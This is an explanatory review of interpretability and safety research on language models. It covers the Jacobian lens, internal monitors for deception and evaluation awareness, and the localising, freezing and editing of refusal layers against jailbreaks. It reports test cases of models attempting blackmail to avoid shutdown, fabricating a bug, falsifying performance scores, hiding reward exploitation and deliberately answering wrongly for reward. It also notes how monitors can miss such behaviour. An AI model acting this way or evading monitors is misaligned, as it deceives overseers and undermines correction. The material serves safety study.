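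The most detailed evidence is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on other Claude models.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens treats an earlier hidden state as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would usually do to it. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final hidden state changes when a number in the hidden state at layer l changes slightly. The effect depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues calculate it for 1,000 short passages and take the average:

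J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here t is the position of the earlier hidden state, and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by J(l), rescale it and apply the model's output matrix to rank tokens. The highest-ranked tokens are those that such a state generally makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. The averaging matters because a hidden state can also affect the output for reasons specific to one passage.

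In the invented example from the first section, the output vectors are "slow" = (1, 0) and "Slow" = (0.6, 1). Suppose the middle layers store the state's two numbers in reverse order, so that the state for "slow" is (0, 2), and later layers switch them back. The logit lens would give "slow" a score of 0 and "Slow" a score of 2. Multiplying by J(l) first turns the state into (2, 0), so the intermediate answer, "slow", scores 2 and "Slow" scores 1.2.

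The Jacobian lens uses rates of change, which a fixed addition doesn't alter, so unlike a tuned lens it doesn't add what later layers usually add. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" 38 per cent of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments in earlier layers.

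Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate answer that appeared in neither the question nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered the most answers in every set and the tuned lens the fewest, but the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. On those questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigned to the intermediate answer changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either of the other lenses.

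### Which layers it can read

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings are mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth, they show topics, plans and intermediate answers, and the same word often ranks near the top over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they show the next token.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" across successive layers, and the rest of the word "crookedly" in the last layers. The calculation did not appear in the copied sentence.

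The lens could be causing the noise in the early layers, since those layers are furthest from the final state it predicts. To check whether the model itself changes at the start of the readable range, the researchers blended the initial vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, it stayed close to the state for one country until the blend reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly to the state for the other.

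This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so it's good evidence that the boundary is real. But it doesn't rule out intermediate answers in earlier layers.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) had asked for a test of this kind after seeing an earlier draft. Their response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. They also questioned the estimate that about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once, because several words may describe a single idea. Later tests support their doubt. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were readable at any point in the list, counting words that appeared at any layer in the range. Only one or two were readable at a single layer.

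### Following silent steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and recall how many legs it has. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each hidden state contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

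On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate in 54 per cent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate answer took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the final answers directly, which suggests that the model used the intermediate answer before it had computed the final one. This is evidence against the possible objection that the swaps work because the "ant" direction already contains some of the answer "6".

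The clearest sequence comes from the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 correctly answered with 49. At the last position, 21 ranked first about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then changed each intermediate value without using the lens. For example, they took the average hidden state from problems where the value was 30 instead of 21, and added the difference to the model's state at one layer. Changing the 21 altered the answer only when they did it about 71 per cent of the way through the model, and changing the 42 only at about 79 per cent.

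Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers use 21 and 42 differently. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 substantially raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). This is strong evidence that the model carries out these subtasks in order. The experiments on the 15 two-step tasks did not include this kind of test.

Even in this example, the lens shows only part of the computation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to add them in a form the lens can't read. An overseer would see 21 appear without seeing how the model got it. The detailed tracing also covers only one expression, and a short calculation has a more definite order of steps than most tasks people give models.

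Swaps often fail on other tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In the full set of 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. A failed swap may mean that the model used a direct route, or that it stores the intermediate answer in a direction that doesn't match any single token.

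The readable part of a hidden state is small but has a large effect. For 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate answer without using the lens. They then split each probe into a readable part, made from 25 of the lens's word directions, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers swapped along the remainder while holding the readable part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

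### Reproducing the result on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, but it has published code for applying the method to open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

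The intermediate step can therefore also be read in a much smaller model, at about two thirds of its depth. But this is one prompt, and the article doesn't report a swap in Gemma, so we don't know whether the model used "spiders" to reach its answer. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. His replication is included in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues.

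### What a model can do without the readable part

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the readable content by deleting the ten most active word directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Its performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions without answer options fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

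According to Anthropic's summary, the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but these results only partly fit that description. The model also did worse on trivia questions, many of which require only a single fact. The tasks it could still do mostly let it choose from a few options or copy words from a text, and this may be as good an explanation for the results as the difference in how much reasoning the tasks require.

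The removal also reduced performance on school mathematics much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace hidden ones the model would otherwise use. If so, monitors would gain most from a lens when a model answers without writing out its reasoning.

Another test shows how a reading can mislead an overseer. Researchers gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped that language for another, such as French, in its hidden states. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in the language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all of these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the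 model was using it.

The second test used text with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number was readable in its middle layers. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in those layers, and changing them changed the answer. The model had used the line length in both cases, but it was readable through the lens in only one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could miss harmful behaviour in the same way if a model has practised it enough.

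### Tests for deception, hidden goals and awareness of evaluation

In a well-known test scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails, the lens showed "leverage" at the mention of the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model represented the situation as staged.

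To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens related to testing, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7 per cent), compared with none before the removal, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions in the same scenario would help show how much of the change came from disturbing the model's computation rather than from the meaning of these words.

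The audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provide other examples. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Researchers picked these from transcripts whose outcome they already knew, so the cases illustrate what a reading can add but not how often the same words appear in harmless work.

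Two experiments compared deliberately corrupted models with an uncorrupted one. In the first, Anthropic researchers had trained a model on documents about cheating in coding tests and then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests and made each answer begin with "I". At that word, the middle layers often contained terms such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud". A version without the corrupting training had almost none of these terms. Later safety training weakened the signal in the corrupted model but did not remove it.

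However, the words already appeared after the model had been trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating, so they may reflect the subject of its training material as much as any intention. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no signal in any version of the model.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared at the start of its answers even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An overseer who suspects a hidden goal without knowing what it is would have to notice them in a long list of ordinary words.

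Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether training that changes the readable words can change behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, and then tested it without interruptions. In a test where an agent had to report on a bug it had fabricated, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the middle layers. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the original model had no effect.

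### Longer descriptions of a hidden state

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it breaks up longer words and phrases. In the email scenario, it could show blackmail only as the fragment "black". A list of tokens also leaves out how the ideas relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged situation, when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 made up a bug. The model itself was the deceiver only in the last case, and an overseer can't tell which case it is from the word alone.

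A natural language autoencoder uses two models. The first describes a hidden state in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Researchers train them together, scoring each description by how well the second model can recover the original state. The description can be more informative than a list of tokens, but the first model may add plausible details that the state doesn't contain, and the second may learn to use them.

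Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods as tools for an automated auditor, a language model that had to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. Several claims concerned steps that Opus 4.6 had not written out. In one transcript, it planned the rhyme "rabbit" for a couplet. In another, a faulty calculator returned 492, and it gave its own correct result, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy.

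The auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, including these two, but much worse on the rest. In one of those, where the model deliberately gave a wrong answer that earned a reward, the auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder. The lens showed the word "reward", but a list of words wasn't enough for the auditor to establish that the model had registered achieving a hidden goal.

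The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, because the researchers had used its descriptions to decide which claims were true. Because both methods read only one layer, about 71 per cent of the way through the model, the test can show that an unwritten step was present, but not that the model carried out several steps in order.

### From a reading to an alarm

A monitor that runs on every conversation needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, because a person can't study every reading by hand. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple rule for detecting a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. At each position, they took the average score of the words "fictional" and "simulation" in the Jacobian lens, subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, and averaged the result over the readable layers.

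Natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. In a sample of all the flagged positions and 594 others, the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a random flagged position has a higher score than a random unflagged one about 85 per cent of the time.

That is far better than chance but may not be enough for rare events. Suppose a monitor catches half of the 198 flagged positions and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 99 real cases and raise about 938 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. An overseer would need either a much lower false-alarm rate or a quick second check.

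The score did respond as expected in other tests. When researchers rewrote 11 sets of evaluation prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all of them, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Some of the others may not look like tests to the model, so this comparison doesn't show how many cases the score misses.

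A prompt's wording can also cause false alarms. In the experiments where the model copied a sentence, merely mentioning a concept made it readable in most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept had little further effect, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant made the concept readable much less often. A monitor that looked for a dangerous word would therefore flag many conversations that only mention the subject.

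### Probes and the choice of layer

Instead of a lens, a monitor can use a probe trained on, for example, honest and deceptive answers. The probe can detect a property that no single token names, but it detects only what it learned from its training examples.

A probe and a lens can also give different results for the same text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens, but a probe for Python code hardly changed after the researchers had removed the part of it that the lens can read. Across four such properties, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations but sometimes hardly changed the lens. For example, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the tense probe, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

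If deception works in a similar way, a lens might flag a model that is only playing a liar in a story, and a probe might detect features of deceptive text that the model never puts into words. Using both would cover more cases, but an alarm from the lens would have to be interpreted differently from an alarm from the probe.

The best layer for a monitor to read depends on what the monitor has to detect. In one test, a model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. Removing "France" from layers between 75 and 92 per cent of the way through the model made it less likely to name the country. Removing it between 38 and 54 per cent hardly affected naming, but the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when asked to name a different country. The model seems to use "France" in the middle layers to avoid that answer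 and in the later layers to produce it.

The layer where a signal appears also varies between models, as Ahmad and colleagues found for true-or-false judgements, so developers can't copy a layer number from one model to another. If they try every layer and report the best result, as Lu and colleagues did with their probes, they will overestimate how well the monitor works on new data. They should choose the layer using one set of examples and measure detections and false alarms on another.

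Combining layers avoids some of this difficulty. The evaluation-awareness score averages over the whole readable range, which suits a concept that persists through many layers. An average could hide an intermediate answer that appears in only a few layers. A monitor that takes the highest score at any layer would be more likely to catch such an answer, but it would also have more chances to raise a false alarm, so it would need a higher threshold.

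Training pressure can make any internal monitor less reliable, because a model may learn to carry the same information in a form the monitor doesn't detect.

### Detecting a concept or following a sequence

Most monitors only need to detect a concept. For example, a monitor can warn that a model is treating a conversation as a test if it finds that information at some layer. This can work even if the model didn't compute the information as a separate step and its layers don't carry out subtasks in any order.

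Knowing the order helps an overseer find out what the model does with the concept. The lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" just before Sonnet 4.5 began its answer in the email scenario, but the unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. A monitor that treated these words as a sign of coming blackmail would have raised only false alarms. A better monitor would have to distinguish a threat that later layers turn into a plan from one that they reject, as the arithmetic experiments distinguished what later layers do with 21 from what they do with 42.

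## Can safety behaviour be located in particular layers and changed there?

Researchers have found layers that a model's refusals depend on, and developers can make a model harder to misuse by freezing, editing or retraining chosen layers. But researchers have mostly found which layers work well by trying many, and other layers sometimes work nearly as well. Knowing the order in which a model carries out subtasks has so far helped little with these methods.

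### Steering one instruction in a prompt

Yang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a safety use for their findings. If researchers could identify the layers that process a harmful instruction within a prompt, they could intervene there to steer how the model carries it out. For example, if a user asks a model to summarise an email and then write a threatening reply, a filter on the whole prompt would block both requests, while this intervention would stop only the threatening reply.

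Steering usually means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs:

new h(l) = h(l) + α × v

Here v represents the behaviour researchers want, and α sets its strength. Earlier studies had steered broad qualities such as sentiment and style. In 2024, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* applied the method to precise constraints stated in instructions. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) explains that researchers compute v for an instruction by subtracting the hidden states of prompts without the instruction from those of prompts with it.

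In the invented example from the first section, the state at some layer might be (2, 2) for a prompt with a request for a capital letter and (2, 0) for one without, so the difference v is (0, 2). Another prompt without the request produces the state (3, 0), which gives "slow" a score of 3 and "Slow" a score of 1.8. Adding v raises the score of "Slow" to 3.8, and the model writes "Slow". Adding half of v raises it to only 2.8, so the model still writes "slow".

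Steering a single instruction is harder because every layer processes the whole prompt. The method would need layers that matter for the threat but not for the summary. In the TRACE test, only the format constraint had a fairly clear depth, at layers 17 to 20. The model took in the other two kinds of constraint gradually.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured the effect of safety instructions on hidden states at each layer of 14 models, and compared it with the effect of an instruction telling the model it has no restrictions. The two layer-by-layer profiles were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.997. Someone who knew only which layers an instruction affected therefore could not tell whether it made the model more cautious or less.

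The two instructions could still push the hidden states in opposite directions, so a steering method might separate them by direction. It could also act only at the words of the harmful instruction. But attention copies information from those words to later positions, so the method would have to act before the copying happens or at the positions that receive the information. Most experiments have the simpler aim of strengthening a model's refusals in general.

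### Finding the safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that a small group of neighbouring layers matters most for refusing harmful requests. The four models it studied have about 2 to 8 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

The researchers put every question into the same template, so every prompt ended with the same token. That token's initial vector was therefore identical for every question, and any later difference at that position had to come from the question through attention. At each layer, they compared the hidden states at that position for pairs of questions, either two harmless ones or one harmless and one harmful. In the first layers, both kinds of pair differed by about the same amount. From a certain layer onward, the mixed pairs differed more than the harmless pairs, and this gap grew until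 it levelled off. Three of the models were also available without safety training, and those versions showed no noticeable gap.

This gave Li and colleagues a rough range of layers. To refine it, they multiplied the weights in different ranges by a fixed factor and counted how many of 721 harmless questions the model refused. The questions contained verbs that sound dangerous, such as "kill" in "How to kill the process". They took the safety layers to be the range that produced the most refusals when strengthened. In Phi-3-mini, strengthening layers 11 to 15 raised the count from 270 to 368. Layers 10 to 15 gave 350 and layers 11 to 16 gave 311, both still above 270, so the edges of the range are not entirely sharp.

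Li and colleagues describe these layers as the ones that recognise harmful questions, but both tests could equally have found the layers that prepare a refusal. The four models begin their refusals with a few stock phrases, so the hidden states for harmful questions could diverge from those for other questions because the model is about to write "I cannot".

### Freezing them during finetuning

Finetuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. To prevent this, Li and colleagues kept the weights of the safety layers fixed and trained only the rest. The table shows the share of 520 harmful questions that each model did not refuse after finetuning on harmless data. Layers are numbered from 0.

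| Model | Safety layers | Before finetuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

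In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing seven safety layers protected refusals far better than freezing the 19 layers above them, so the choice of layers mattered and the benefit didn't simply come from training fewer weights. Freezing only some of the seven also helped, but less. These comparisons don't show whether freezing a range shifted by two or three layers would have worked as well.

The models lost little ordinary ability, scoring within 1.2 percentage points of normally finetuned models on the MMLU knowledge test. But when one in six training examples was harmful, the two models tested still answered most harmful questions after finetuning, although fewer than without freezing.

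### What later studies found

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) confirms part of this work, locating refusal at reproducible depths across six models. But freezing the layers up to that depth did not reliably protect a model from people who deliberately finetune it on harmful examples, because the changes then happened in higher layers. Li and colleagues had assumed an opponent who doesn't know where the safety layers are and can't submit openly harmful data. The 2026 paper proposes five checks that a localisation should pass before anyone builds a defence on it. Its result resembles Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact to a layer gives almost no indication of which layer is best to edit.

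*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescaled one layer at a time and found that refusals in Llama 3 were most sensitive to layer 13, just above the range in the table. It tested only layer 11 and above, so it couldn't confirm or rule out most of that range. It then used hidden states to find training examples likely to weaken refusals, so that developers can leave them out. Of layers 11 to 31, layer 13 identified these examples best. This is fairly good evidence that layer 13 was useful for more than the test that had found it.

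According to *SLDR* (2026), earlier studies overlooked that strengthening a layer can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the layer. *SLDR* uses both kinds of layer in a defence that repairs a small set of them after finetuning and applies the repair only under certain conditions.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far hidden states pointed in a direction associated with harm, using 500 harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 in every model tested, rather than within a narrow band. This doesn't contradict the freezing results, because a signal can build up over many layers while a few of them have the largest effect on whether the model refuses.

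### Editing layers to resist jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues tried to make models resist jailbreaks by changing the weights of selected layers.

They first tested which layers a model needs in order to refuse plainly harmful requests, and found them mostly in the early part of the network. Next, they used the logit lens on jailbreak prompts to find layers that favoured a harmful answer. For each layer, they divided the score of the harmful answer's token by the highest score of any token. If "Sorry" had 0.6 and "Sure" had 0.4, the ratio would be 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. They counted a layer as "toxic" if its average ratio was above 0.5, and in both models they used the last three layers, 29 to 31, as the toxic layers. Finally, they edited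 the early layers and some middle ones so that the toxic layers would favour a refusal, and left the toxic layers' own weights unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also call early layers "safety layers", but they define the term differently. They looked for layers the model needs in order to refuse, and in Llama-2-7b-chat they chose layers 4 to 6. Li and colleagues looked for the layers that add the most refusals when strengthened, and arrived at layers 6 to 14 in the same model. Layers that meet one criterion needn't meet the other. Li and colleagues say that the two ranges differ entirely, although both include layer 6.

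The comparison across layers in Mistral-7B is the most useful part of the study. The table gives the score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to general questions out of 10, and the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak.

| Edited layers | MT-Bench | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26 | 96% |
| 4 | 6.94 | 21% |
| 13 | 7.13 | 25% |
| 26 | 7.04 | 87% |
| 2–9 | 6.64 | 9% |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 7.08 | 11% |
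| 2–6 and 26–28 | 6.78 | 24% |

Layer 13 was outside the safety layers, where the researchers had located the model's defences, but editing it alone worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and did less harm to ordinary answers. Layer 26 was a poor choice, perhaps because an edit that late has only a few layers left in which to affect the output.

Editing only early layers stopped the most jailbreaks but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They chose a mix of early and middle layers because it performed well in this comparison. Their analysis of the model narrowed the search, but it would not have been enough on its own to identify layers 13 to 15.

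### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to disrupt the hidden states it needs for writing harmful text, rather than to get better at recognising dangerous requests.

The training compares the hidden states of the original model with those of the new one. On harmful text, the penalty is

max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new state)

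On harmful text, the penalty is highest when the new state points the same way as the old one. If both are (3, 4), for example, their cosine is 1. If training turns the state to (−4, 3), which is at right angles to the old one, the penalty falls to 0, and turning it further doesn't lower the penalty. On harmless text, the penalty is the distance between the two states, so a change from (3, 4) to (3, 1) gives a penalty of 3. Training therefore scrambles the states for harmful text and preserves the rest. Only the penalty on harmful text counts at the start of training, but the two count equally by the end.

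Zou and colleagues applied the first penalty at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers. They chose their settings based on performance against a validation set of attacks. The ablations in the paper's main text vary the training data and the loss function, not the layers, so they don't show whether other layers, such as 8 and 18, would have worked equally well.

The results were strong for the time. The average success rate over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent in Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Llama 3. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 points. The average score on six standard tests was unchanged in Mistral and fell by half a point in Llama 3, though both models lost about two points on HellaSwag, one of the six. However, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) argues that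 the claims of robustness may be too optimistic.

On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent and Llama 3's from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. The refusal test also took into account how improbable the text was, because a model whose states have been scrambled may write nonsense instead of a polite refusal, and either is useless to a user with a harmless question. General ability tests can easily miss this problem because they contain few questions that sound dangerous.

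A second experiment suggests that the exact layers may not matter much. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data to stop the model when it began to write something harmful. The probes read layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama 3. In Llama 3, the better probe reduced the average attack success rate across five test conditions from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1 per cent. The probes faced an easier test, because the attackers didn't know about them. Still, the last layer of Llama 3 contained enough information for a useful defence, even though circuit breakers intervene at much earlier layers.

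### How researchers choose a layer for steering

Steering research shows most clearly how people choose layers, because an intervention at one layer is easy to repeat at all the others. Most of the evidence is about general traits rather than refusals.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a typical search for the layer to steer. The search first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and finds the one where the behaviour changes most. It then tests that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, at nine strengths from −2 to 2. For each of these layers, it adds the largest increase in the behaviour to the largest decrease. It picks the layer with the highest total, so the choice doesn't require knowing what that layer does. Suppose steering at layer 14 can raise the probability of a behaviour by 0.30 or lower it by 0.10, while steering at layer 18 can raise or lower it by 0.22.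 The search picks layer 18, because its total is 0.44 and layer 14's is 0.40.

The search also hides differences between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) notes that standard methods use whichever layer works best on average, and trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the best set of three layers for each prompt. Across the prompts where steering had an effect, these sets included 8 to 17 different layers for each combination of task and model. Some sets performed so similarly that repeating the run could change which was best. The paper therefore recommends judging a replication by how much of the improvement it recovers, not by whether it finds the same layers.

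If steering works almost equally well at several layers, the best layer is only weak evidence of where the model carries out a subtask. The residual stream carries an added vector to later layers, so steering at layer 14, 15 or 16 may have much the same effect.

However, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TopoSteer* that steering at a bad layer can be worse than not steering at all. They choose a layer without testing any interventions. At each layer, they calculate for every example the difference between hidden states with and without the behaviour, treat these differences as points, and measure the shortest set of lines that connects them all. For differences of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the shortest connection has a length of 3 + 4 = 7. They report that this predicts good layers better than methods that measure how clearly a layer separates examples with the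 behaviour from those without it. This avoids a trial-and-error search, but it relies on the shape of the data rather than on an account of what the layers do.

Depths measured by the TRACE test can be roughly compared with results from steering models to follow instructions. The test suggests that Qwen2.5-7B has taken in format constraints by about layer 20 of its 28. If so, increasing the model's attention to such an instruction should have little effect above that layer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses a method of this kind, which alters the stored information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. The layers most sensitive to the method were early to middle ones, and varied with the task.

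That fits the measured depths, but only loosely, because the studies used different benchmarks and "early to middle" covers so many layers that it would fit almost any result except a very late one. A stricter test would measure the depth of a constraint first, use it to predict the best steering layer, and then check the prediction by steering at every layer.

Steering an instruction too strongly also damages the rest of the answer. The same paper calls this oversteering, and its method reduces the strength as the model writes if the steered text becomes implausible. So the layer that scores best on a test of obedience may not be best for a user who also wants well-written text.

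### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might refuse a harmful request in two steps, first recognising the harm and then deciding what to do about it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that one step can occur without the other.

In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a clear danger signal at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that in models that had become less safe after finetuning for reasoning, a probe could still identify harmful requests with 0.98 accuracy, but a probe for the decision to refuse or comply failed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* likewise found that harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to separate after finetuning had disrupted refusals.

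These results don't prove that a model recognises harm and then refuses because of it. A probe may separate the prompts by subject or vocabulary rather than by anything the model treats as dangerous. The decision probe may also have failed because finetuning changed how the model represents its decision. But if recognition and decision are separate steps, developers who want to restore refusals would need to repair the connection between them, since better recognition wouldn't help. In that case, they could also use the surviving danger signal as an alarm, even in a model that no longer acts on it.

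*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* comes closest to choosing layers by what they do. It compared how much finetuning had changed each layer's hidden states for harmful and for harmless requests. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was greatest in layers 15 to 19, where the states for harmful requests had changed 25 to 50 per cent more than those for harmless ones. The decision probe, applied to the model before finetuning, identified the same layers. The paper then targeted these layers with a defence. It still searched all the layers, but for a particular step in the computation rather than for whatever improved the final score.

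Steering a single instruction, as proposed, would require more than these two steps. In the email example, the model would also have to decide about the threat separately from the summary. Li and colleagues measured hidden states at the end of the prompt, where attention has combined information from the whole prompt. If the model makes only one decision there for everything in the prompt, steering it would stop the summary as well as the threat.
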